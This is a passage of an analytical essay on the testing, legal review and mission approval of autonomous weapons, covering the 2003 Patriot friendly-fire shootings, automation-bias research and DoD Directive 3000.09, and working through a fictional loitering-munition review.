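Understanding how a weapon works helps testers judge which differences in conditions matter. The Harpy responds only to radar signals, so an engineer can say in advance that the colour of the fields makes no difference but that a civilian radar with a similar signal might. Testers can then pool results from summer and winter and concentrate on the radars. With an image-recognition network, nobody may know which differences matter, so the case for pooling results is much weaker.

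A commander can also start from the tests and choose an operating area to match them. If the testers worked only on open farmland in dry weather, the commander can exclude woodland from the area and postpone the launch if it starts to rain. A large area that resembles the test sites may be easier to judge than a small one with a feature the tests didn't include, such as a scrapyard.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

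The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them with software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the better-documented case, soldiers launched the missile themselves, so the Patriot was not strictly acting as an autonomous weapon. But they acted on the software's classification, and the inquiries show how a weapon that works well can surprise the people who use it.

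The Patriot performed well by the measure its designers cared about most. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot battalions had operated reliably. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet (5,500 m), when a Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal. They got no reply and fired. Both men on board died.

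The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found that one of several contributory factors was the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. They covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, which in this report's terms means that the target profile was too broad for the area.

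The people who planned the return routes had not taken the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles into account. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also had no codes loaded for the simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that did not show in the cockpit.

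The board found that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the shooting. Waiting would probably have prevented it too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board put the time available for the decision at about a minute. Hawley's 2007 US Army Research Laboratory report on Patriot's operators, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated this event using the flight recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions the time in passing. With a minute, the crew could have watched the track for a while before deciding.

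Investigators at US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. Officials there attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because transponders sometimes fail, and with thousands of flights over Iraq and Kuwait, planners could have expected some aircraft to return without a working one.

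The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, military investigators attributed the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley, who took part in a separate Army study of both shootings, warns against putting too much blame on the operators. Earlier operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

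Hawley's emphasis is unsurprising, since his laboratory exists partly to argue for more attention to operators, but a Defense Science Board task force supports much of it. The task force found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. It also estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could lead a unit to fire on one.

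Two aircraft wrongly destroyed in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would need more than 60,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was lower than that. But there were so few real targets that the two shootings made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, as Hawley notes. The designers and planners had not foreseen an airspace in which almost every aircraft was friendly.

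Shooting down one's own aircraft does not breach the rules that protect civilians, but an airliner without a working transponder could have been shot down too. The commanders also had information that would have made the shootings easier to foresee. Besides the misclassifications in earlier tests, many training exercises had shown that the encrypted IFF worked poorly. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the IFF.

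The Army then changed the software and tried out a new command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reports that in a later operational test, wrongful engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". He thinks the soldiers' poor training was part of the reason, and that it also weakened the test as evidence about the new software. An error rate measured with badly trained operators, or with the engineers who built the weapon, may not hold for the people who will use it in war.

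### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated systems "automation bias". Because of it, an operator who could stop a bad strike may let it go ahead, and a commander may accept an assurance about the weapon without asking whether it applies to the operating area.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured this tendency with a simplified military task in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the image hidden. In most rounds they then received advice that they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

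How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. With everything else held at its average, the predicted rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the first answer may be wrong and the advice right. The figures are therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine than of how often they are wrong to do so.

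*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is more directly relevant to soldiers. It reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. The paper's text gives the rate at which people changed their answers as 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the civilians, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%. By either set of figures, the cadets switched about 40% less often.

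In the easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' study, where participants could have checked the advice against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets are less prone to such errors and think military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time. The civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets were also volunteers without combat experience, and they took part three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more common. The result may still be right, but it is weak evidence that training will keep an officer alert when a weapon has behaved well for months.

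Reliable automation may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more over-reliance errors with an automated aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A commander who has sent the same munition on 20 missions without a wrongful strike will probably trust it. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the commander can conclude only that the chance of a wrongful strike is below about 14% per mission, and only for missions like those 20.

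People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's output when it is correct. When the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board's task force recommended giving operators more control. That may have been right for the Patriot, but more control helps only if operators have some basis for knowing when the machine is wrong.

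The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment did look for such a basis. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Civilians reacted almost identically to both descriptions. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right separately from the description, so the label "extensively tested" gave the cadets no reason to expect better advice. Kahn and colleagues still take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life. A commander makes a mistake similar to the cadets' by launching in August, relying on a report that says "extensively tested" when the tests never included harvest time.

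## Legal review before a weapon is fielded

The description "extensively tested" helps a commander only if someone has already checked what the tests covered and where the weapon could lawfully operate. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I makes the state responsible for this. A party to the Protocol that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

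### The duty and who carries it out

Lawyers who review a design while engineers are still studying it can stop an unlawful idea before much money is spent on it, but they have no test results. At adoption they have results, but by then commanders are waiting for the weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, "new" means new to the state concerned, so an army that buys a munition another army has used for years still has to review it. The article also covers methods of warfare, so a new way of using an old weapon can need a review, for example when an army that launched munitions one at a time starts launching them as a swarm.

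A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is unlawful in all circumstances, but one that confuses delivery vans with armoured cars might be lawful in a desert and unlawful in a suburb. The review remains manageable because, under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, reviewers judge the weapon's normal, expected use and need not foresee every misuse.

States review their own weapons. No international body collects the reviews and no state has to publish them, so nobody knows exactly how many states conduct them. The usual estimate is that around twenty of the Protocol's 175 parties have a standing procedure. Others may review weapons informally, or trust a seller who had no reason to study the buyer's terrain. The United States, which is not a party, has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. A state that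 never joined still may not use indiscriminate weapons, and it could hardly avoid them without examining what it buys.

### Why place matters more than for a rifle

A lawyer reviewing a rifle looks mainly at the ammunition, because international law prohibits bullets that expand in the body. The result is the same whether the rifle will be used in a forest or a market square, because a soldier decides whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, software identifies the targets, so the review has to cover part of what the soldier would have decided. Its result therefore depends on what else in the area might match the target profile.

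Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares the anti-personnel mine with Phalanx, the automatic gun that protects American warships against missiles. Neither can tell a lawful target from a civilian, yet most states have banned the mine, while Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, attributes the difference to where the weapons are used. Hardly anything except an attacking missile comes at a warship fast and low over the sea, so the gun rarely has to make that distinction. He says the United States kept some anti-personnel mines for a similar reason, relying on better technology and restrictions on where soldiers may lay them.

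The comparison also shows that a finding for one place settles little about another. The US Army later took the Phalanx gun ashore to protect bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells, and switched to ammunition that destroys itself in the air because rounds that would have dropped into the sea could now land on houses. A warship in harbour raises a milder version of the same problem, with light aircraft overhead and a town behind the quay.

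In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, also distinguishes between places where autonomous weapons might be used. He accepts that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use the context to decide which. A reviewer would struggle to design tests that covered such situations.

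### One review, step by step

A team of lawyers and engineers reviewing the fictional loitering munition before the army fields it would start with a description of its trigger, warhead, number of strikes, exact software version, and behavior when it loses its radio link or satellite signal. A manufacturer's brochure would not be enough. If a weapon can accept several target profiles, each profile needs its own legal finding.

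Next, the reviewers need the staff who ordered the weapon to describe the environments where it is meant to be used. The description has to be more specific than "countryside" and name anything that affects the weapon's errors or the harm it causes, such as traffic, farm machinery, weather, buildings, and the enemy's likely decoys and jamming.

The team then matches the test evidence to each environment. If the munition made no false match in 3,000 trials on dry farmland, the 3/n rule supports an error rate below one in 1,000. If it also made none in rain, but in only 200 trials, the rule supports only a rate below 1.5%, and at 1.5% a false match among 350 vehicles would be almost certain. The team should also ask for the failures found during development, because an average error rate would hide the false matches on combine harvesters.

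Their findings might look like this:

| Environment | Target profile | Fictional finding |
|---|---|---|
| Dry farmland outside harvest time | Armoured vehicles | Lawful for up to two hours, with at most 51 civilian vehicles expected and exclusion zones around buildings |
| The same farmland at harvest time | Armoured vehicles | Unlawful until engineers correct the confusion with harvesters |
| Farmland in rain | Armoured vehicles | No finding, because there were too few trials |
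| Towns | Armoured vehicles | Unlawful unless an operator can stop the strike |
| Anywhere civilians drive | All vehicles | Unlawful |

More trials could turn the "no finding" entry for rain into an approval, but they would not change the "unlawful" entry for the all-vehicle profile, because a weapon that recognised vehicles perfectly would still hit civilian ones. Until the trials take place, the commander should treat both entries as prohibitions.

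At an error rate of one in 1,000, a limit of 51 vehicles keeps the chance of a false match just under 5%. The fictional team chose the 5%, since no rule of law sets a percentage. A limit on vehicles fits the danger better than a limit on area, which can permit a busy motorway and forbid an empty desert. The vehicle limit rules out the mission as planned, with its 350 vehicles, but allows the half-hour search of the 5 km square (50 vehicles) and the two-hour search of the whole square behind roadblocks (35). However, the commander needs a traffic count to apply it, whereas anyone can measure an area on a map.

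The conditions set in a legal review protect no one if they stay in a file. The army has to put them into doctrine and training. The Patriot crews, for example, had never learned in training what earlier tests had revealed about their software. It would be even better to build the conditions into the planning software, so that the program blocks a search in a town unless the planner confirms a working link.

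### When the software or the place changes

If engineers retrain the munition's software to recognise a new model of tank, the findings on blast and fragments still hold because the warhead is unchanged. But retraining can change any of the software's errors, including those unrelated to the new tank, so the 3,000 clean trials are evidence about a version of the software that the army no longer uses.

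Software updates can arrive faster than lawyers can review them. If a supplier delivers a new version every week and a review takes ten days, the unit will always be flying a version that nobody has finished reviewing. The army could freeze the software for the length of a campaign, but the enemy would then have longer to find its weaknesses. Alternatively, the lawyers could approve the update procedure in advance. Every version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and certain changes, such as a new type of target, would always require a full review. The engineers should not see all of the tests, or they may tune the software to pass them.

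Moving a weapon to a new area can matter as much to its legal review as updating its software. If the army moves a munition from farmland to a port full of container cranes and tracked loaders, the same software will encounter objects it was never tested on. A new enemy with better decoys has a similar effect, even in the same area.

### Directive 3000.09 as it stands

In addition to the legal review, the United States requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three check the test results,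 the training, the completed legal review, and the arrangements for detecting changes in the environment, the data, and the way troops use the weapon.

The list for the first approval requires a weapon to keep to the intended time and place, or else break off or ask an operator. The list for the second approval omits this requirement, but a general policy paragraph applies it to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

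The directive sets no numerical limit on area or duration. A commander who intends to search 10,000 square kilometres for nine hours satisfies the requirement if the weapon stays inside the area and stops on time. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego described the directive as ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), which is right only in the sense that somebody sets a limit. Protection for civilians depends more on a neighbouring item, which requires the weapon's design and planned use to account for risks to "non-targets".

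The fictional munition would need both approvals. Its profile covers a type of vehicle, which the directive's glossary does not count as a "specific target group", so the munition is not semi-autonomous. If an operator had selected one tank formation for it, it would not have needed the senior officials' approval. The unclear case of the scattered tanks therefore has practical consequences. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse the categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

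Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, engaging only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

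Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive doesn't cover mines at all.

The exemption for defence reflects the record of weapons like Phalanx, which operate under supervision, close to the people they protect, and have to react faster than a person can. But it would apparently also cover a Patriot battery shielding a base against ballistic missiles. The shootings of 2003 happened during that kind of defence, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was supervised. The exemption makes sense for a gun at sea but much less for a missile battery under a busy air route, and the directive does not distinguish between them.

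The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As worded, the waiver applies only to that review, so the armed services still have a separate duty to obtain legal reviews.

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. A new environment can therefore require approval even if the software has not changed. The "substantially" test is weak because twenty small updates may add up to a different weapon even though none was substantial alone, and because the service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether new approval is needed. The directive partly compensates by requiring further tests after any change to the system. It also requires the regional and other combatant commanders to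 use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval, so that conditions set in a review bind the people in the field.

### Pressure to approve faster

The directive's 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, set a 90-day deadline for an update, which passed on 3 September, and also orders a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. As of November 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Congress may also act. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the panel's vote does not make them law.

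A rewrite might not change much. The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The June memorandum gives reasons to expect either looser or stricter rules, because it orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires testing and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a good aim for engineers, but a reviewer can't rely on it, because tests provide evidence only about conditions that someone thought to test.

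A recent order on counter-drone weapons, many of which do not select their own targets, suggests how quickly the Pentagon now wants reviews done. According to a Pentagon release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and offices should share completed reviews. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon in the same configuration and "use case" unless a material change creates a new risk. This limit is reasonable if "use case" includes the surroundings. If it only means "shooting down small drones", a safety review for a desert airfield could also be used for a base beside a housing estate. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*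 that the Pentagon has since corrected what appears to be the same order.

Ten days may be enough if the evidence is good, and the deadline could keep offices from letting requests sit for months. It is less certain that the evidence is good. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these gaps are.

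The GAO has firmer figures on staff. According to Military Times in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's implementation plan were unfinished in April. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with that plan. Officials can therefore mark this requirement as met while nearly half of the plan's tasks remain unfinished.

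### Britain, Australia and the contract

Britain and Australia are both parties to the Protocol. In Britain, lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews. The ministry's 2016 paper *UK Weapon Reviews* sets out the method, under which lawyers look at a weapon at successive decision points in its procurement. They also consider whether the law is likely to change in a way that would affect the weapon, although the text of Article 36 does not require this. The lawyers work in the same centre as the people who write doctrine, so they can easily pass on any conditions they set.

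Australia's 2019 working paper for the Geneva expert group describes legal review as one of a series of controls, which run from design and testing through training and certification to limits on use for each deployment and an evaluation afterwards. The Australian system relies less than the American directive on one decision by senior officials and more on many smaller ones. That should make it easier to notice a change of environment, provided each office passes on what it learns. Neither country routinely publishes its individual reviews, so outsiders can compare the procedures but not how strictly each country applies them.

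Both systems depend on what the buyer asked for at the start. The peace research institute SIPRI (2026), which published the studies by Boulanin and colleagues, argues that the Geneva talks have concentrated on the conditions for lawful development and use, while armed forces put those conditions into practice during procurement. That is when they specify how people and the machine will interact, conduct the legal review, and check that the weapon does what its makers claim. SIPRI's report examines how states are changing procurement to make it faster.

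A reviewer's access to information depends largely on the purchase contract. If the buyer did not pay for the test logs, the failure cases and a description of the training data, the supplier may treat them as trade secrets, and the lawyers will have to work from a summary. The June memorandum calls for contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated purpose is to protect American troops from interference by suppliers or adversaries, but this measure would also help ensure that the version in the field is the one the lawyers reviewed.

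Faster procurement also changes when the legal review has to happen. Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, introduced in 2024, favours buying an early, usable version and improving it in service. A single review at purchase suits that model badly, because the army expects the weapon to change afterwards.

### Should approval carry more of the weight?

If the evidence about a weapon comes from developers and testers, one can argue that they should also carry the legal responsibility for it. Corn reaches a version of this view by treating the soldier as an autonomous weapon system. Even after training, no commander can be certain how a soldier will decide under fire. Sending soldiers into battle is still lawful because the law presumes that training and responsible command will lead them to comply. Corn thinks an outright ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic, and argues that states should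 field such a weapon only when they can validate that it gives at least as much confidence in legal compliance as a soldier does. Much of the legal assurance would then come from the people who develop and approve the weapon rather than the commander who launches it.

There are good reasons to rely on legal review for some of the scrutiny that would otherwise fall to the commander. Officials have months, engineers and thousands of trials, while a captain at the front may have an afternoon and no way to examine the software. Blaming the captain for a hidden flaw would not protect the next village, but correcting it during development would fix every copy of the munition.

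But Corn's Phalanx example counts against moving the whole legal judgment to the review stage. Officials can safely approve the gun because of where ships use it, but they are not on board when a captain decides whether to switch it on in harbour. Their review can establish that the weapon will seldom hit the wrong thing under certain conditions, but only somebody who knows the area on the day can tell whether those conditions hold.

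Another objection is that, on the ICRC's reading, the law places the duty to judge an attack on those who plan it or decide on it, and procurement officials do neither. If the munition killed a farmer, the commander could point to the approval, and the officials could point to the commander's choice of area. The analogy with the soldier also fails, because a court can try a soldier who shoots a civilian but cannot try a munition. A state that relieved the commander of responsibility would therefore have to make some official answerable instead. Corn could reply that commanders would remain responsible for respecting the conditions. That seems right, but it means they would still do much of the work of judging attacks.

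Ramos doubts that anyone could validate such a weapon for close combat, because he thinks it would lack judgement and that more data will not supply it. His own experience is mixed evidence for this view. In 2009 his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He concedes that software combining the sensor feeds might have exposed the contradiction. His conduct afterwards supports his position better, since he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

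The case for relying on approval is therefore strongest for what testers can measure, such as how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank on dry farmland. Approval cannot account for facts that did not exist when the officials signed it. If they found the fictional munition lawful with at most 51 civilian vehicles in its reach, a commander who cannot count the vehicles cannot rely on that finding.

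## Legal and operational review of a single mission

The fictional weapons review cleared the loitering munition for dry farmland, provided the commander expects at most 51 civilian vehicles within its reach. In the mission review, the legal and operational check of one planned use of a weapon before activation, someone has to count the traffic, compare it with that limit and have the authority to stop the launch. The staff may have only an hour for this review.

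### From a target to a profile and an area

Armed forces already check planned attacks through a process called targeting. Sari describes NATO's version, the joint targeting cycle, as a gradual narrowing. Staff apply operational, legal and other criteria to a pool of candidate targets until the commander approves some of them for attack. NATO puts known targets, such as a bridge, through a six-phase process called deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is a faster procedure for targets that are found too late to include in the plan, such as a rocket launcher leaving its shelter.

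Either way, the staff get information on a particular object, including how much harm to expect around a chosen aim point. The fictional munition has no aim point, and no pilot will look at the target before releasing the weapon.

Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only the last steps of selection, such as matching an object with a profile, because their sensors and computers are far more limited than those of a headquarters. This creates a problem for the review, because a munition without a radio link will keep searching with the instructions it had at launch. If an aid organisation reports at 12:10 that its lorries are about to enter the square, the headquarters can warn every pilot in the area, but it cannot update the munition.

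### The legal adviser

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". It does not require a lawyer to clear every attack, and it leaves states to decide which level is appropriate. Because the commander makes the decision, a favourable opinion from the adviser does not relieve the commander of responsibility.

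This arrangement works less well for loitering munitions because a small team can launch one, while legal advisers usually work at much larger headquarters. If the team's leader also sets the operating area, that leader makes the hardest legal judgement with no lawyer nearby. A state could let teams launch the weapons but reserve the choice of area for commanders who have an adviser. That seems a sensible reading of "appropriate level", since most of the legal questions depend on the area.

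The legal adviser needs someone who understands the tests to judge whether 200 trials in rain without a failure are enough, and intelligence staff to say where the tanks are likely to be. The adviser's job is to work out which facts the legal conclusion depends on and to record which changes would overturn it.

Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, includes a short checklist for drone missions in its booklet for Ukraine's armed forces, *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026). Planners are to confirm the target, from two independent sources where feasible, check for protected objects within the strike radius, assess proportionality and consult a legal adviser "where required". The crew may launch only when every point is confirmed or a superior commander has given authorisation. Accepting authorisation in place of confirmation is a weakness, because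 a superior who takes over the decision still cannot waive the law behind the checklist.

The checklist also fits autonomous weapons badly. The booklet defines them in the usual way, but the checklist says the operator keeps the final decision on engagement. A crew that followed the checklist literally could never launch the fictional munition to strike on its own.

These are recommendations, so they are weak evidence of what Ukrainian crews do. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but this does not establish who clears the missions or how. It is unclear how often a legal adviser reviews a mission before launch.

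### Checking the request against the weapons review

In the fictional mission, the request reaches brigade headquarters at 10:30 for a launch at noon. The request is to use the armoured-vehicle profile across the whole 10 km square for two hours. The weather is dry and the harvest has not begun.

The reviewers can take many of their questions from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a collection by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It describes fictional military situations in which a commander might use a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) and attaches legal questions to each. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), the compendium contains 43 scenarios and offers no answers. The compendium appears to be the "field manual"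 that, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR previewed for delegates in Geneva in March 2026.

One of the compendium's general questions is what the commander needs to know before deciding to use the weapon. In this case, the commander first needs to know whether the weapons review covers the mission. The profile, season and weather all meet the review's conditions, and a technician confirms that the munition runs the software version the lawyers examined. But 350 civilian vehicles would pass through the square in two hours, so the reviewers cannot approve the request as it stands.

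They may still find a version of the mission they can approve. Scouts have seen fresh tank tracks leading into the north-east quarter of the square. A half-hour search of that quarter would bring about 50 civilian vehicles within the weapon's reach, one fewer than the limit. That margin is too small to rely on without knowing how accurate the traffic count is.

Suppose a drone takes one photograph of the quarter, showing 12 civilian vehicles. If each vehicle stays ten minutes, the munition would encounter an estimated 12 × (1 + 30/10) = 48 vehicles in half an hour. Because traffic varies at random, the photograph is compatible with a true average of 6 to 21 vehicles at the usual 95% confidence level. If the average were 21, the munition would encounter 84 vehicles.

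Four photographs taken 15 minutes apart, showing 50 vehicles in total, give a better estimate. The average number present at any one time is probably between 9 and 16.5. Even at the top of that range, a 20-minute search would bring only 49 vehicles within reach, while a 30-minute search could still bring 66. The reviewers can therefore defend a 20-minute search much more easily. It may lose little effectiveness, because a munition that flies at 100 km/h and detects vehicles up to 2 km to either side can cover the quarter about five times in 20 minutes.

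### Exclusion zones and expected harm

The village is 3 km outside the north-east quarter, but the quarter contains 40 farmhouses. The munition's fragments reach 100 m, and the reviewers add 50 m in case it misses. Circles with a radius of 150 m around the 40 farmhouses take up about 2.8 of the quarter's 25 square kilometres, or 11%.

If the satellite signal is jammed, the zones must be widened to allow for the munition's position error. At a drift of 1 km per hour, the error reaches about 330 m after 20 minutes, and the widened zones would cover most of the quarter, even allowing for overlap. After three minutes the error is only 50 m, and the zones cover a fifth of the quarter. The reviewers therefore require the munition to stop searching after three minutes without a satellite signal. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that planners reason this way, starting from what the law requires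 and working back to what the weapon must be able to do.

This munition will not attack a tank parked beside a farmhouse. The commander can still attack the tank by other means after somebody has looked at the house.

On average, there are 0.2 civilian vehicles within 100 m of a tank on a road. A munition that breaks off its attack when it detects one, but fails to detect one in ten, would therefore catch a civilian vehicle in about one strike in 50. Hardly anyone would call that excessive for destroying a tank. The reviewers have to consider separately the chance, just under 4%, that the munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank.

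In a scenario about forces massing on a border, Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask about secondary effects on treelines, fields and rural roads. In this mission, a burning tank could set fire to ripe crops. The munition performed best in tests in dry weather, when a fire would also spread fastest. The reviewers should find out the wind direction and exclude fields from which a fire could reach houses.

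### Other ways to attack

In every scenario, the compendium has reviewers ask whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon used for the same purpose. The fictional brigade, for example, has drones that an operator steers through a fibre-optic cable. Both armies in Ukraine fly such drones because jamming does not affect the cable. The brigade's cables are too short to reach the quarter. If they were long enough, the operator could look at each vehicle before striking, and the duty to take precautions would probably require the commander to try these drones before the autonomous weapon.

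If the brigade had two autonomous munitions, one with a radio link that resists jamming and one without, the commander might have to use the first. The ICRC thinks the duty to take precautions may require choosing the autonomous weapon that a person can quickly deactivate. It also says that technical features, such as automatic deactivation, do not by themselves fulfil the duty.

Comparing an autonomous weapon with other weapons also helps show whether there is a good reason to use it. In one of the compendium's scenarios, a mobile air-defence system hides in a crowded city and switches on its radar only briefly. In the favourable variant, intelligence places the system within one block, so a person could probably select it and there is less need for an autonomous search. The best argument for an autonomous weapon in this variant is speed, since it could strike in the few seconds while the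 radar is on. In the adverse variant, civilian antennas use overlapping frequencies and people live all around, so an autonomous search would be useful but hard to justify.

### Recall and the end of the approval

The reviewers name one operator who can stop the mission. When the munition reaches the quarter, it starts its search only if it receives a signal from the operator, so that the commander can act on news that arrives during the flight. Without the signal, it flies to an empty field and destroys itself there.

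The enemy may cut the link after the search has begun. Geneva Call's booklet recommends that an autonomous system then switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. If the system switched as soon as it lost the link, a hill that blocked the signal for a few seconds could end the mission.

How long the munition may continue without a radio link depends on how quickly the observers' last report can go out of date. The observers on the approach roads give 15 minutes' notice of a convoy, but people fleeing the village, 3 km away, could reach the quarter in three minutes. The reviewers therefore allow three minutes, the same as for loss of the satellite signal.

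They also list the events that void the approval:

| Event | Who would notice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The launch slips past 12:15 | Launch crew | The staff count the traffic again |
| Technicians install new software | Technicians | The munition goes back to the weapons reviewers |
| Rain begins | Observers | The operator stops the search |
| Traffic rises on the approach roads or in the village | Observers | The operator stops the search |
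| The enemy tanks withdraw or surrender | Front-line units | The operator stops the search |
| Friendly troops enter the quarter | Brigade headquarters | The operator stops the search |
| Three minutes pass without a radio or satellite signal | The munition's software | The munition breaks off and self-destructs in the empty field |

A condition does little good if nobody can notice when it fails. If the brigade has no observers near the village, for instance, the reviewers should shorten the search or refuse it. They also need to make sure front-line units know whom to call.

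### Three outcomes

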